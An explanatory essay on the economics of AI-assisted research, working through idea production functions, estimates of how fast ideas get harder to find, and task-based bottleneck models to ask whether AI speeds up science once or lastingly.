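# Does AI that assists human researchers speed up science lastingly or only once?

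## What a one-time gain and a lasting gain are

In AI-assisted research, artificial intelligence does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Scientists use AI to make predictions, review literature, write code, build datasets and edit papers, and some fields have specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. Growth economists treat these tools as a change in how a society produces knowledge, and they disagree widely about how large the effect will be. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare two prominent positions. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise the economy's productivity by no more than 0.55% in total over ten years. He excludes changes to the process of science because he thinks large ones are unlikely in that time. Charles Jones has considered, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, a world in which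 AI takes over part of innovation and growth rises to perhaps 10% a year.

Part of the disagreement is about how long a gain lasts. Suppose every laboratory in a field adopts an AI tool that doubles what scientists achieve in a year. In the first year, the field advances twice as fast as before. Whether it still does so thirty years later depends on whether discoveries become harder to make as knowledge accumulates, and on whether the tool keeps getting better.

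### The idea production function

Growth economists link research effort to new knowledge with a formula that they call the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. In a single field it might be corn yield per hectare or the number of transistors on a chip; for a whole economy it is usually productivity. The term dA/dt is how much A rises in a year. R is research input, the combined output of all research tasks, whether people or machines do them. The constant δ is research productivity, which sets how much progress a given input produces at a given level of technology.

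The exponent λ describes duplication among research projects. At λ = 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of progress at that moment. When λ is below 1, parallel projects partly repeat each other, so doubling the input raises the rate by less, for example by only 41% at λ = 0.5.

The exponent β describes how fast research gets harder as knowledge grows. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate of technology, g, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

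g = δ R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, the denominator is always 1, and constant effort gives constant percentage growth for ever. Paul Romer built his 1990 model of growth on this assumption, and Agrawal and colleagues keep it in theirs. If β is above 0, every advance enlarges the denominator, and research input has to keep rising just to hold growth where it is. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, works out where such an economy settles. Growth is steady only when numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, that is, when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Hence

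long-run g = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

Research productivity, δ, has dropped out of the expression. With β above 0, a tool that multiplies δ once cannot change the long-run growth rate at all, however large the multiple. Three outcomes are therefore worth keeping apart:

- One-time gain: technology ends up higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to the old value, at once or over years.
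- Lasting gain: the growth rate of technology stays above its old value. With β = 0 a single rise in research productivity is enough. With β above 0, research input has to grow faster than it used to, year after year.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: the growth rate keeps rising, because progress itself increases research input.

The formula also gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose each 1% rise in technology raises research input by k%, for instance because better technology makes it cheaper to run more AI researchers. The numerator then rises by about λk% and the denominator by about β%, so growth speeds up with every advance if λk is larger than β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, each 1% rise in technology would have to raise research input by more than 3%.

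### One doubling of research productivity

The first example is a field where β = 0, research input is constant and technology grows by 1% a year. The AI tool doubles δ, which raises growth to 2% a year, and under the formula growth stays at that rate. After a century, technology is about 7.4 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times without the tool.

Now let β = 3 and λ = 1, and let research input grow by 3% a year, which gives the same long-run growth of 3%/3 = 1%. The tool again doubles δ. Since R and A have not yet moved, growth jumps to 2%. But A^3 now grows by 3 × 2% = 6% a year while R still grows by only 3%, so the ratio between them, and with it the growth rate, starts to shrink by about 3% a year: from 2% to roughly 1.94% after one year. The shrinking slows as growth comes down and ceases when growth is back at 1%. In symbols, g changes at the rate g × (3% − 3g), and the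 solution that starts from 2% is

g(t) = 1% / (1 − ½ e^(−0.03t))

After 23 years e^(−0.03t) has fallen to one half, which makes the growth rate 1%/0.75, or about 1.33%.

To find the final level of technology, A, we can rearrange the growth formula as A^3 = δR/g. In the long run g is 1% with or without the tool, and R is the same in both cases, but δ is twice as large with the tool. So A^3 is twice as large, and A is 1.26 times as large (the cube root of 2).

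| Years after the doubling | Growth rate | Technology compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | same |
| 10 | 1.59% | 8% higher |
| 23 | 1.33% | 14% higher |
| 50 | 1.13% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% higher |
| Long run | 1.00% | 26% higher |

A one-time gain can be large. At 1% a year, a 26% lead amounts to 23 years of progress, and the field keeps that lead. Both the size of the gain and how long it takes to arrive in full depend heavily on β. Charles Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% back to 1%: 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. The eventual lead from one doubling is also larger when β is smaller. It is 26% at β = 3 and 100% at β = 1, and at β = 0.2 technology reaches 32 times its level without the tool. People alive when the tool arrives would find it hard to tell that last case from a lasting gain.

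One-time gains are also hard to tell from lasting ones in the historical record. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones attributes more than 80% of that to changes that cannot go on for ever: more schooling, fewer barriers between talented people and the jobs that suit them, more people in paid work, and a rising share of them in research. Longer schooling alone added about half a percentage point a year until education levels levelled off in the 1990s. Population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, added 0.3 points. One-time gains thus kept growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, so a few decades of faster science after AI arrives would not prove that the gain was lasting.

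### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which tests the hypothesis that β = 0. If β = 0, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it should stay constant over time. They calculated an "effective" number of researchers, which also accounts for equipment, by dividing total research spending by the cost of a skilled worker. The paper tracks this ratio of growth to researchers for the American economy as a whole, for individual firms, and for computer chips, crops and the treatment of diseases.

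Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. For about four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An eighteenfold rise over four or five decades is growth of 6 or 7% a year. Since growth in chip density held steady, β (with λ = 1) must be close to 6 or 7% divided by 35%, or about 0.2, the lowest value in the study. β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, where productivity growth was flat or falling while the number of researchers rose steeply, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. They found β above 0 in almost every case they studied.

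People disagree about what these numbers measure, and one complaint is about units. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, the writer grants that ideas are getting harder to find on this measure but asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. If ten researchers raise a crop's yield from 100 to 102 in one year, and fifteen later raise it from 200 to 204 in a year, the gain per researcher rises from 0.20 units to 0.27. Yet growth is 2% in both years, so percentage growth per researcher falls by a third. Chips are an extreme case. Transistors per chip rose by a factor of several hundred thousand while research effort rose by a factor of 18, so the number of transistors each researcher added per year rose by a factor in the tens of thousands.

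Whether this complaint is right depends on β. In the formula with λ = 1, absolute progress per unit of research is δA^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. The critics are right that chip researchers achieve more and more in absolute terms. But they are wrong about the whole economy if its β is anywhere near 3, because at that value, as Jones points out, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder to make.

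The choice of units also changes the answer to the laboratory question. If β is 1, absolute progress per year is δ times research input, so a tool that doubles δ permanently doubles the units of progress made each year. But the percentage growth rate drifts back to where it would have been, because the level of technology also ends up twice as high. A biologist who counts solved problems would say that the field now moves twice as fast permanently, while an economist would call the same history a one-time gain. Economists prefer the percentage measure because living standards have risen by a fairly steady percentage each year. In the definitions above, "lasting" refers to a lasting change in the percentage growth rate.

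Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that the study infers the growth of ideas from the growth of output, without observing ideas directly, so anything else that slows output, such as regulation or a change in competition, raises its estimate of β. They also note that choosing a separate β for each industry and period makes it possible to fit any data. Using census records of American firms since 1977, they instead examine separately how many patents firms get for their research spending and how much firms grow when they patent more.

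Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, a pattern that had led earlier economists to think ideas were running out, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The decline was in the part of growth that all firms share and that their own patents do not explain.

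If patents are a fair count of ideas, this is strong evidence against a β of 3 for ideas themselves, but it does not establish that β is 0. If each patent stands for a fixed amount of new technology, patents per dollar will rise whenever β is below 1, as with the transistors. A rising count per dollar conflicts with every positive β only if each patent stands for a fixed percentage improvement, and even then δ might have risen for other reasons. Fort and colleagues caution that patents cover only some ideas, that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth, and that their estimates are not causal.

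The two readings have different consequences for AI, as Goldschlag and Ozimek explain in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation (Goldschlag also co-wrote the patent study). If the yield per researcher has fallen, a large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy lacks. If firms still find ideas as easily as ever, the obstacle comes after discovery, perhaps in the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest. In that case, many more new ideas may raise living standards less than the growth models predict, though technology in a given field could still advance faster.

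### Tasks, bottlenecks and the difference between assistance and replacement

So far the AI tool has doubled everything that scientists achieve. Real tools speed up particular tasks, and how much this adds to research input depends on how the tasks fit together. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, (no relation to the model of Charles Jones above) treats research as a range of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do, and combines their outputs into a single total. With just two equally important tasks, say analysis (x) and experiments (y), his formula becomes

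R = ((x^θ + y^θ)/2)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output.

The case θ = −1, where σ is one half, has a simple interpretation. Picture a study that takes six months of experiments followed by six months of analysis. An AI tool that doubles the speed of analysis shortens the study from twelve months to nine, so the laboratory completes 1.33 times as many studies. If analysis becomes ten times faster, the study takes 6.6 months and the laboratory completes 1.82 times as many. If analysis takes no time at all, six months of experiments remain, and the laboratory completes exactly twice as many. The formula gives the same numbers, and other values of σ give very different ones:

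| Elasticity of substitution | Analysis 2 times faster | Analysis 10 times faster | Analysis instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| σ = 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| σ = 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
| σ infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | 5.50 | no limit |

A bottleneck is a task, input or stage that limits total output however much there is of the others. Here the bottleneck is experiments. Moving people from analysis to experiments would raise the limit. If that doubled the output of experiments, research input at σ = 1/2 could rise to at most four times its old level. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls bottlenecks "weak links" and illustrates them with computing. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive,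 because someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing and which hypothesis to test.

The two formulas together show how much a bottleneck can limit the gain from faster research. Doubling the speed of analysis raises research input by a third at σ = 1/2. With β = 3 and λ = 1, growth then jumps from 1% to 1.33% and falls back, and technology ends up 10% higher. Even unlimited analysis speed only doubles research input if nobody moves to experiments, which gives the same 26% final gain as the worked example above. The gain from progress on a fixed set of tasks is limited in this way whenever σ is below 1 and the other tasks don't improve.

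In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a researcher would. Human-only tasks therefore include those that AI cannot yet do and those that it can do only at a higher price than a researcher. The AI task share, α, is the fraction of tasks that AI does, and the human-only share is 1 − α.

Assistance means that α is below 1, so AI does some research tasks and only humans can do the others. Agrawal and colleagues expect this to continue for a decade or so, because they think human judgment will be hard to imitate where data are scarce. The remaining human tasks need not be intellectual, since running an experiment or a clinical trial can hold up a project as much as choosing its question can. Replacement means that α equals 1, so AI does every research task. Research input can then grow as fast as machines multiply and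 improve, without waiting for more scientists, which makes self-sustaining acceleration possible, though a high β still works against it.

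## Models in which AI does a fixed set of research tasks

A laboratory that adopts an AI tool has to decide what to do with the money the tool saves. The two-task example above left out this decision; analysis became faster, and the people running experiments carried on as before. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory, firm or public institute divides a fixed research budget among many tasks to make the fastest progress it can. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks that AI does, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

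### A laboratory with a fixed budget

In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI, so Jones's share of machine tasks, γ, is at least as large as the AI task share α. Jones takes wages and machine prices as given.

To make the most of its budget, the laboratory does more of the tasks that cost less per unit. A unit of a human task costs c_h, the wage divided by the amount a researcher does. A unit of a machine task costs c_m, the cost of running the machine divided by the amount it does. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much more of the cheaper task the laboratory does. If one task costs a quarter as much per unit as another, the laboratory does 4^σ times as much of it.

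Jones's main case is again θ = −1, or σ = 1/2. The laboratory then does twice as much of a task that costs a quarter as much, and so spends half as much money on it. Adding up over all tasks gives the price of one unit of research input:

P = [γ c_m^(1−σ) + (1 − γ) c_h^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

A budget of D dollars buys R = D/P units. At σ = 1/2 the price simplifies to

P = (γ√c_m + (1 − γ)√c_h)²

In Jones's standard example, machines do half of all tasks and take a third of the budget. This requires machine work to cost a quarter as much as human work. Each machine task then takes half as much money as a human task, which splits the budget one third to two thirds. With human work at $1 a unit and machine work at $0.25, a unit of research costs (½ × ½ + ½ × 1)² = $0.5625. Jones also assumes λ = 1, so halving this cost would double the speed of progress at that moment.

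### Better machines at the same tasks

Suppose machines account for a third of a laboratory's spending and become 1% more productive. The laboratory can then do the same work with 1% less machine spending, which frees a third of 1% of its budget and buys a third of 1% more research. In the short run, a 1% improvement in machines therefore raises research by s%, where s is the machine share of research spending. Jones often uses one third for s because labour makes up about two thirds of research and development spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries.

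For large improvements this rule is too optimistic, because the laboratory spends a smaller and smaller share of its budget on work that has become cheap. If machines become k times as productive, the price formula gives

speed-up = [1 − s + s k^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 1/2, the gains tail off quickly:

| Productivity of machines | Speed of progress | Machine share of spending afterwards |
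|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 times | 1.23 | 26% |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 times | 2.04 | 5% |
| infinite | 2.25 | 0% |

We can check the bottom row with the worked example. If machine work is free, its term is zero and a unit of research costs (½ × 1)² = $0.25 instead of $0.5625, a reduction by a factor of 2.25. Researchers still have to do half of all tasks at the old cost.

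Even this ceiling is too high for AI alone, since language models can't replace particle accelerators or laboratory buildings. Jones therefore considers a case in which AI does half of the machine tasks and the other machines stay as they are. A unit of research then costs (¼ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ½ × 1)², or about $0.39, so infinitely good AI makes progress 1.44 times as fast.

The gain is smaller still if AI is brilliant at some of its tasks and mediocre at others. Suppose AI becomes 100 times as productive at half of its tasks and doesn't improve at the rest. The ordinary average of 100 and 1 is about 50, but at σ = 1/2 the laboratory gains only as much as if AI had become 3.3 times as productive at all of its tasks. Ordinary test scores are therefore a poor guide to how useful AI is in research. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San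 Francisco, points out that 98% is an excellent mark in a mathematics exam, but a rocket with 2% of its systems wrong is likely to fail. He would prefer tests that break a real research project into its parts, such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that a grader can mark one by one.

The ceiling also means that if β is above 0, endless progress at a fixed set of tasks yields a one-time gain. Suppose machines improve by 20% a year forever, always at the same tasks. In the first year, this raises research input by about 6%. After 13 years, when machines are about ten times as productive as at the start, the annual increase is about 2.5%, and after 25 years it is less than 1%. Research input levels off at 2.25 times its original level.

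### Adding tasks once

Progress can also come from AI taking over work that people used to do. Jones considers a single expansion of this kind, in which AI takes over some fraction of today's human tasks and people keep the rest. (If the range goes on widening year after year, the long-run result can be different, and the next section takes up that case.)

How much the laboratory gains from handing over a task depends on how much cheaper the machine is than a researcher. If the two cost the same per unit of work, handing over the task changes nothing. In the worked example, machines cost a quarter as much, and research would become 2.25 times as fast if they took over every remaining human task. Making the machines infinitely good at only the tasks they already do would, by coincidence, give the same speedup.

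The speed-ups are large when AI takes over more tasks and machines also get better at the tasks they do. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and all machines become infinitely good, people do three eighths of all tasks instead of half. The price of research falls to (⅜)², or about $0.14, which is a quarter of the original price, so progress is 4 times as fast. If AI instead takes over 90% of the human tasks, people do one twentieth of all tasks, the price falls to (1/20)² = $0.0025, and progress is 225 times as fast.

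At σ = 1/2, halving the tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling. If AI did 95% of human tasks instead of 90%, the ceiling would rise from 225 to 900. Forecasts of the maximum speed-up therefore depend heavily on the last few tasks, which are also the hardest to predict.

Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at a tenfold speed-up, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. To reach it, AI has to take over about half of today's human tasks (53%, by the formula), even if it does them infinitely well. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks helps far more than doing them better. Machines have to be roughly 100 times as productive as they are now if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

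Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a brilliant AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, if more than half of the human tasks have to happen outside the computer, the number of geniuses hardly matters and progress would be less than ten times as fast.

The answer will differ between fields. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work in those fields is thinking. He expects a much smaller speedup in particle physics and drug development, where so much of the work is experiment. In his talk, he adds algorithm design and machine learning to the fields that would benefit most, because researchers there already do all their work on a computer.

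### When scientists are scarce

A different formula gives lower ceilings. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines did a fixed set of tasks infinitely well while the output of every other task stayed the same. They apply the question to the whole economy, but the arithmetic works for research too. In the formula that combines tasks, R^θ is a sum with one part for each task, and each part's share of the sum equals that task's share of spending. When θ is negative, making a task's output infinite removes its part from the sum. If the infinitely productive tasks had a spending share of s, then 1 − s of the sum remains, and output rises by a factor of

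(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 1/2 this is 1.5, while Benjamin Jones gets 2.25. His figure is higher because the laboratory in his model hires more researchers with the money it saves on machines. Infinitely productive machines cost nothing per unit of work, so the third of the budget that used to pay for them goes to salaries. At an unchanged wage, that pays for 1.5 times as many researchers. They speed up the human tasks by a further factor of 1.5, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

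A single laboratory can hire at the going wage, so 2.25 is the right ceiling for it. But if every laboratory in the world saves a third of its budget and tries to hire, salaries rise because there are no more immunologists than before. Benjamin Jones defends the assumption of fixed prices by noting that research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That argument is good for computers and electricity, which laboratories buy from the same suppliers as everyone else, but weaker for specialised scientists, who take years to train. For all of science, 1.5 is the better estimate over the first few years, and the figure could then rise towards 2.25 as more people enter research.

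Scarcity lowers the other ceilings in the same proportion, provided that researchers whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain:

| Human tasks that AI takes over, all machines infinitely good | Fixed budget, unchanged wage | Fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| a quarter | 4 | 2.7 |
| half | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 225 | 150 |

With a fixed number of researchers, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 61% of human tasks instead of 53%. If researchers also can't switch tasks, as when a statistician can't simply start running mouse experiments, the formula of Jones and Tonetti applies directly. AI that took over a quarter of the human tasks would then only double the speed of progress.

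### What remains in the long run

All of these speed-ups are measured at the moment AI improves, and their later effect depends on β. With λ = 1, a lasting increase in research input multiplies the final level of technology by the speed-up raised to the power 1/β, as in the earlier example of one doubling.

At β = 3, the estimate for the American economy, a 2.25-fold speed-up eventually raises the level by about 31% (the cube root of 2.25 is 1.31). If the level was growing 1% a year before the speed-up, this is a permanent lead of 27 years. The 1.44-fold speed-up from AI that covers half of the machine tasks raises the level by 13%, and the 225-fold speed-up makes it about six times as high. At β = 0.2, the value for computer chips, the 2.25-fold speed-up would eventually multiply the level by 58, though this would take centuries.

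Benjamin Jones agrees that a burst of AI progress will probably have larger effects at first than in the long run, where progress is measured in percentages. He also describes a more hopeful scenario, in which AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years at that rate, people would be about 50 times as rich as today and roughly three times as rich as they would be at 1.8%.

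Raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% multiplies it by 1.44, the same factor by which infinitely good AI at half of the machine tasks would speed up research. If the faster growth lasted 150 years, productivity would be three times as high as it would otherwise be. But at β = 3, one such speed-up of research would leave productivity only 13% higher, because a fixed set of AI tasks can't keep research input growing faster than before for that long.

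### How strong the bottlenecks are

Nearly all the numbers above assume that σ is one half. The ceilings change a great deal with other values. For infinitely good machines with a one-third share of spending, they are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fixed budget, unchanged wage | Output of other tasks unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| σ = 0.3 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| σ = 1/2 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
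| σ = 2/3 | 3.38 | 2.25 |
| σ = 3/4 | 5.06 | 3.38 |
| σ = 1 | no limit | no limit |

The direct evidence for a σ of one half comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They estimated a formula like the one above separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. According to Jones, σ was below 1 in all of them and about one half in the median field.

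However, the study measures how much the weaker members of a team hold back its work, so it compares people, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, and they may. But the effect of a weak co-author on a team could easily differ from the effect of slow experiments on a laboratory with very fast analysis. He suggests settling the question with experiments that vary the input to one research task at a time and measure the effect on the result.

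Estimates from the wider economy point to bottlenecks at least as strong. Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, most of which find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these figures as an upper limit on σ between tasks, because firms also respond to prices by moving tasks from workers to machines, which makes the measured elasticity higher than it would be if each task stayed where it was. They use 0.3 themselves. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. This fall would be expected if σ is below 1. However, none of this evidence is specifically about research, where bottlenecks could be weaker.

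Jones also draws an analogy with Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how a system's speed depends on the speed of its parts. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step and that step becomes instantaneous, the program runs 1.5 times as fast. This is the result for σ = 1/2 when nothing else changes, and the laboratory above with six months of experiments and six months of analysis follows the same rule. The analogy suits a project with a fixed sequence of steps, but it fits less well when scientists can work on several steps at once or replace some experiments with extra analysis.

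Earlier research tools greatly sped up particular tasks without speeding up research as a whole to the same degree. A computer can invert the matrix for a large regression in a minute, a calculation that Jones reckons would take him a lifetime by hand. Statistical analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet economics did not start to advance ten times as fast when statistical software arrived. Telescopes and microscopes vastly improved on the human eye, but astronomers still do not know what dark matter is. Jones similarly points out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape but leaves most of the work of designing a drug undone.

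I find these cases suggestive but not decisive. Jones concedes in his talk that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. Harder problems could also explain these cases. If β is well above 0, a new tool gives a burst of progress that then fades, even when bottlenecks are weak. Over fifty years, strong bottlenecks and harder problems would produce much the same record.

The machine share of one third is also questionable. It counts all research spending other than salaries, including buildings, chemicals and electricity, and Jones warns that AI cannot replace much of this. If a field spent 5% of its budget on tasks that AI does, infinitely good AI at those tasks would speed it up by only 11% at σ = 1/2. So for a field that has barely started to use AI, nearly all of the potential gain lies in tasks that AI doesn't yet do.

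Finally, the ceilings are based on the assumption that research will keep requiring the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as better ways of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But some new methods make a task unnecessary. If a simulation became accurate enough for chemists to skip a round of laboratory tests, those tests would drop out of the price formula, just as if a machine did them for free. A task that now limits the pace of research may therefore stop limiting it even if no one finds a way to speed it up.

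New tools can also create work for people. Jones reports comments by the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computing transformed several key tasks but people still do a high share of the important ones. Jones adds that new instruments may require new human tasks, which would hold down the share of tasks done by machines. So a fixed list of tasks can mislead in either direction.

### Bottlenecks between fields

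A faster laboratory speeds up one field, but speeding up the whole economy requires combined progress in many fields. Jones expects slow fields to hold back fast ones, much as slow tasks hold back a laboratory, and calls this the "double bottleneck". The idea rests on the economist William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes very productive, its products become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slow industries come to dominate the economy.

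If an economy spends half its income on products of fields where AI has raised growth from 1% to 10% a year, and half on products of fields where growth stays at 1%, overall growth starts at the average of the two, 5.5%. But if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of product is 0.5, the fast-growing fields' share of spending falls to 29% after 20 years and to about 10% after 50. Overall growth falls with it, to 3.6% and then 1.9%, even though the fast-growing fields still grow by 10% a year.

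Computing is the most extreme real case. Jones says that over the past five decades the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17, while productivity across the whole economy has roughly tripled. Farming shows a similar pattern. A combine harvester brings in millions of pounds of corn in a day, and food has become cheap at the farm gate, but a restaurant meal still needs a cook and a waiter, as it did fifty years ago. Americans now spend more on eating out than on computers.

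Health has a similar structure, because a person needs every vital organ to work. If heart disease were cured, cancer, dementia and diabetes would still limit how long people live, so a large rise in life expectancy would require faster progress against many diseases at once.

How much this second layer of bottlenecks matters depends on which fields AI speeds up. Past machines mostly improved farming, manufacturing and transport. Services such as education, insurance and government became a large part of the economy partly because nobody knew how to make them much more productive. Jones thinks AI may suit these services better than earlier technologies did, because much of the work in them is cognitive, such as diagnosing patients, writing legal briefs and drafting contracts.

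## Models in which AI takes on more research tasks every year

When AI does a fixed set of tasks, research input levels off because people still do everything else. If AI keeps taking over part of the remaining work, that limit keeps rising, and a one-time gain can become a lasting one. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents the standard model of this process.

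### A constant fraction of the remaining tasks

Aghion and colleagues first consider a single increase in the share of research tasks done by AI, after which the share stays constant. As in the earlier examples, this gives a one-time gain if β is above 0 and σ is below 1, and a lasting gain if β is 0. Growth also stays higher if σ equals 1, because a growing economy can keep adding machines, and machines now count for more in research. If σ is above 1, research can do without people, so growth explodes even if AI never takes over another task. This is one reason they treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

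They then let AI take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If the fraction is 10%, people do 90% of tasks after one year, 81% after two and 35% after ten. People never run out of tasks, but they crowd onto fewer and fewer of them. The number of researchers per task therefore grows exponentially even if nobody new enters the profession, and this has the same effect as a growing scientific workforce. If n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and q is the fraction of remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year, then

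long-run g = λ × (n + q/(1 − σ)) / β

For comparison with the first worked example, let β = 3, λ = 1 and n = 3%, which gives growth of 1% a year without AI. If σ is one half and AI takes over 1.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, research input grows by 3% + 3% = 6% a year and technology by 2%. Growth settles at 2% even though AI takes over half of those tasks only after 46 years. In the first example, a one-time doubling of research productivity by an AI tool raised growth to 2% only for a moment.

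Aghion and colleagues apply the same idea to the production of goods. In their simulation, people do all the tasks at first, and machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines' share of income rises from zero to about one third and stays there. People still earn about two thirds of income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero, because their tasks are essential and expensive, while the machines' tasks have become cheap.

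In that model, machines never improve at a task they already do, and growth becomes steady only as the human-only share approaches zero. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) let machines improve at such tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, this 2024 model can have steady growth even when automation is far from complete, because two forces offset each other. Better machines lower the machine share of spending, as in the laboratory with a fixed set of tasks, while newly automated tasks raise it.

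The laboratory in the previous section illustrates the balance. Machines do half of its tasks and take a third of its budget. If they improve by 6% a year and σ = 1/2, this improvement alone lowers the ratio of machine spending to salaries by 3% a year. If the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks also rises by 3% a year, and machines do the new tasks as cheaply as the old ones, machines' share of the budget stays at one third. Research input then grows by at least 2% a year, a third of 6%, for as long as this continues. Machines do 68% of tasks after 25 years and 82% after 50. With the same improvement but no new machine tasks, the yearly gain would fall from 2% to 1.1% after 25 years and 0.6% after 50.

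### Two limits on research input

The growth formula above assumes that there is always enough AI for the tasks it can do. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He models AI research, but the arithmetic holds for any field. In his model, L researchers work alongside an amount X of AI labour, measured in researcher equivalents. If X is 300, AI does as much work on its tasks as 300 researchers would.

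If AI labour is unlimited, only the human tasks hold research back. L researchers share a fraction 1 − α of the tasks, so each of these tasks gets L/(1 − α) researchers instead of L. In the formula that combines tasks, the AI tasks' part of the sum drops to zero, which leaves

R^θ = (1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^θ

Since θ = 1 − 1/σ, solving for R gives the most that research input can be when people do the remaining tasks:

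human limit = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2, the exponent is −2, so halving the human-only share quadruples the limit. The two-task laboratory had the same fourfold limit when analysis took no time and the analysts moved to experiments.

The human limit does not depend on how much AI labour exists. Now suppose that AI can do every task but the amount of AI labour is limited. For a given total amount of labour, L + X, research input is highest when every task gets an equal share, and it then equals that total. So research input can never exceed L + X, however many tasks AI can do.

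Between these extremes, research input at σ = 1/2 follows a simple formula:

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

It applies as long as AI puts at least as much labour into each of its tasks as people put into theirs. If AI is scarcer than that, some researchers go back to tasks that AI could do, and research input is exactly L + X. For 100 researchers, the numbers are:

| AI task share | X = 300 | X = 10,000 | X unlimited (human limit) |
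|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 396 | 400 |
| 75% | 400 | 1,468 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 400 | 5,525 | 10,000 |

With 300 researcher equivalents of AI, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 75% to 90% does not increase research input, because all 400 units of labour are already in full use. With 10,000, the same increase nearly quadruples research input. But if AI can do only half of the tasks, going from 300 to 10,000 researcher equivalents increases research input by just a third.

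In the long run, research input grows at the rate of whichever limit grows more slowly. If AI labour grows by 10% a year and the human limit by 30%, research input grows by 10%. For a lasting gain, the human-only share must therefore keep shrinking at a steady proportional rate, and AI labour must keep growing, faster than the number of researchers if that is growing too. The causes of these two trends do not matter. AI labour can grow because companies build more data centres, and the human-only share in biology can shrink because computer scientists make better models, even if no biological discovery helps improve AI.

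### A human-only share that halves every five years

Suppose σ = 1/2, β = 3 and λ = 1, the number of researchers is constant, and they have as much AI labour as they can use. At first people do all the tasks and technology grows by 1% a year. AI then halves the share of tasks that only people can do every five years. This quadruples the human limit every five years, a continuous growth rate of about 28% a year, so technology can grow by up to 28%/3, or about 9%, a year.

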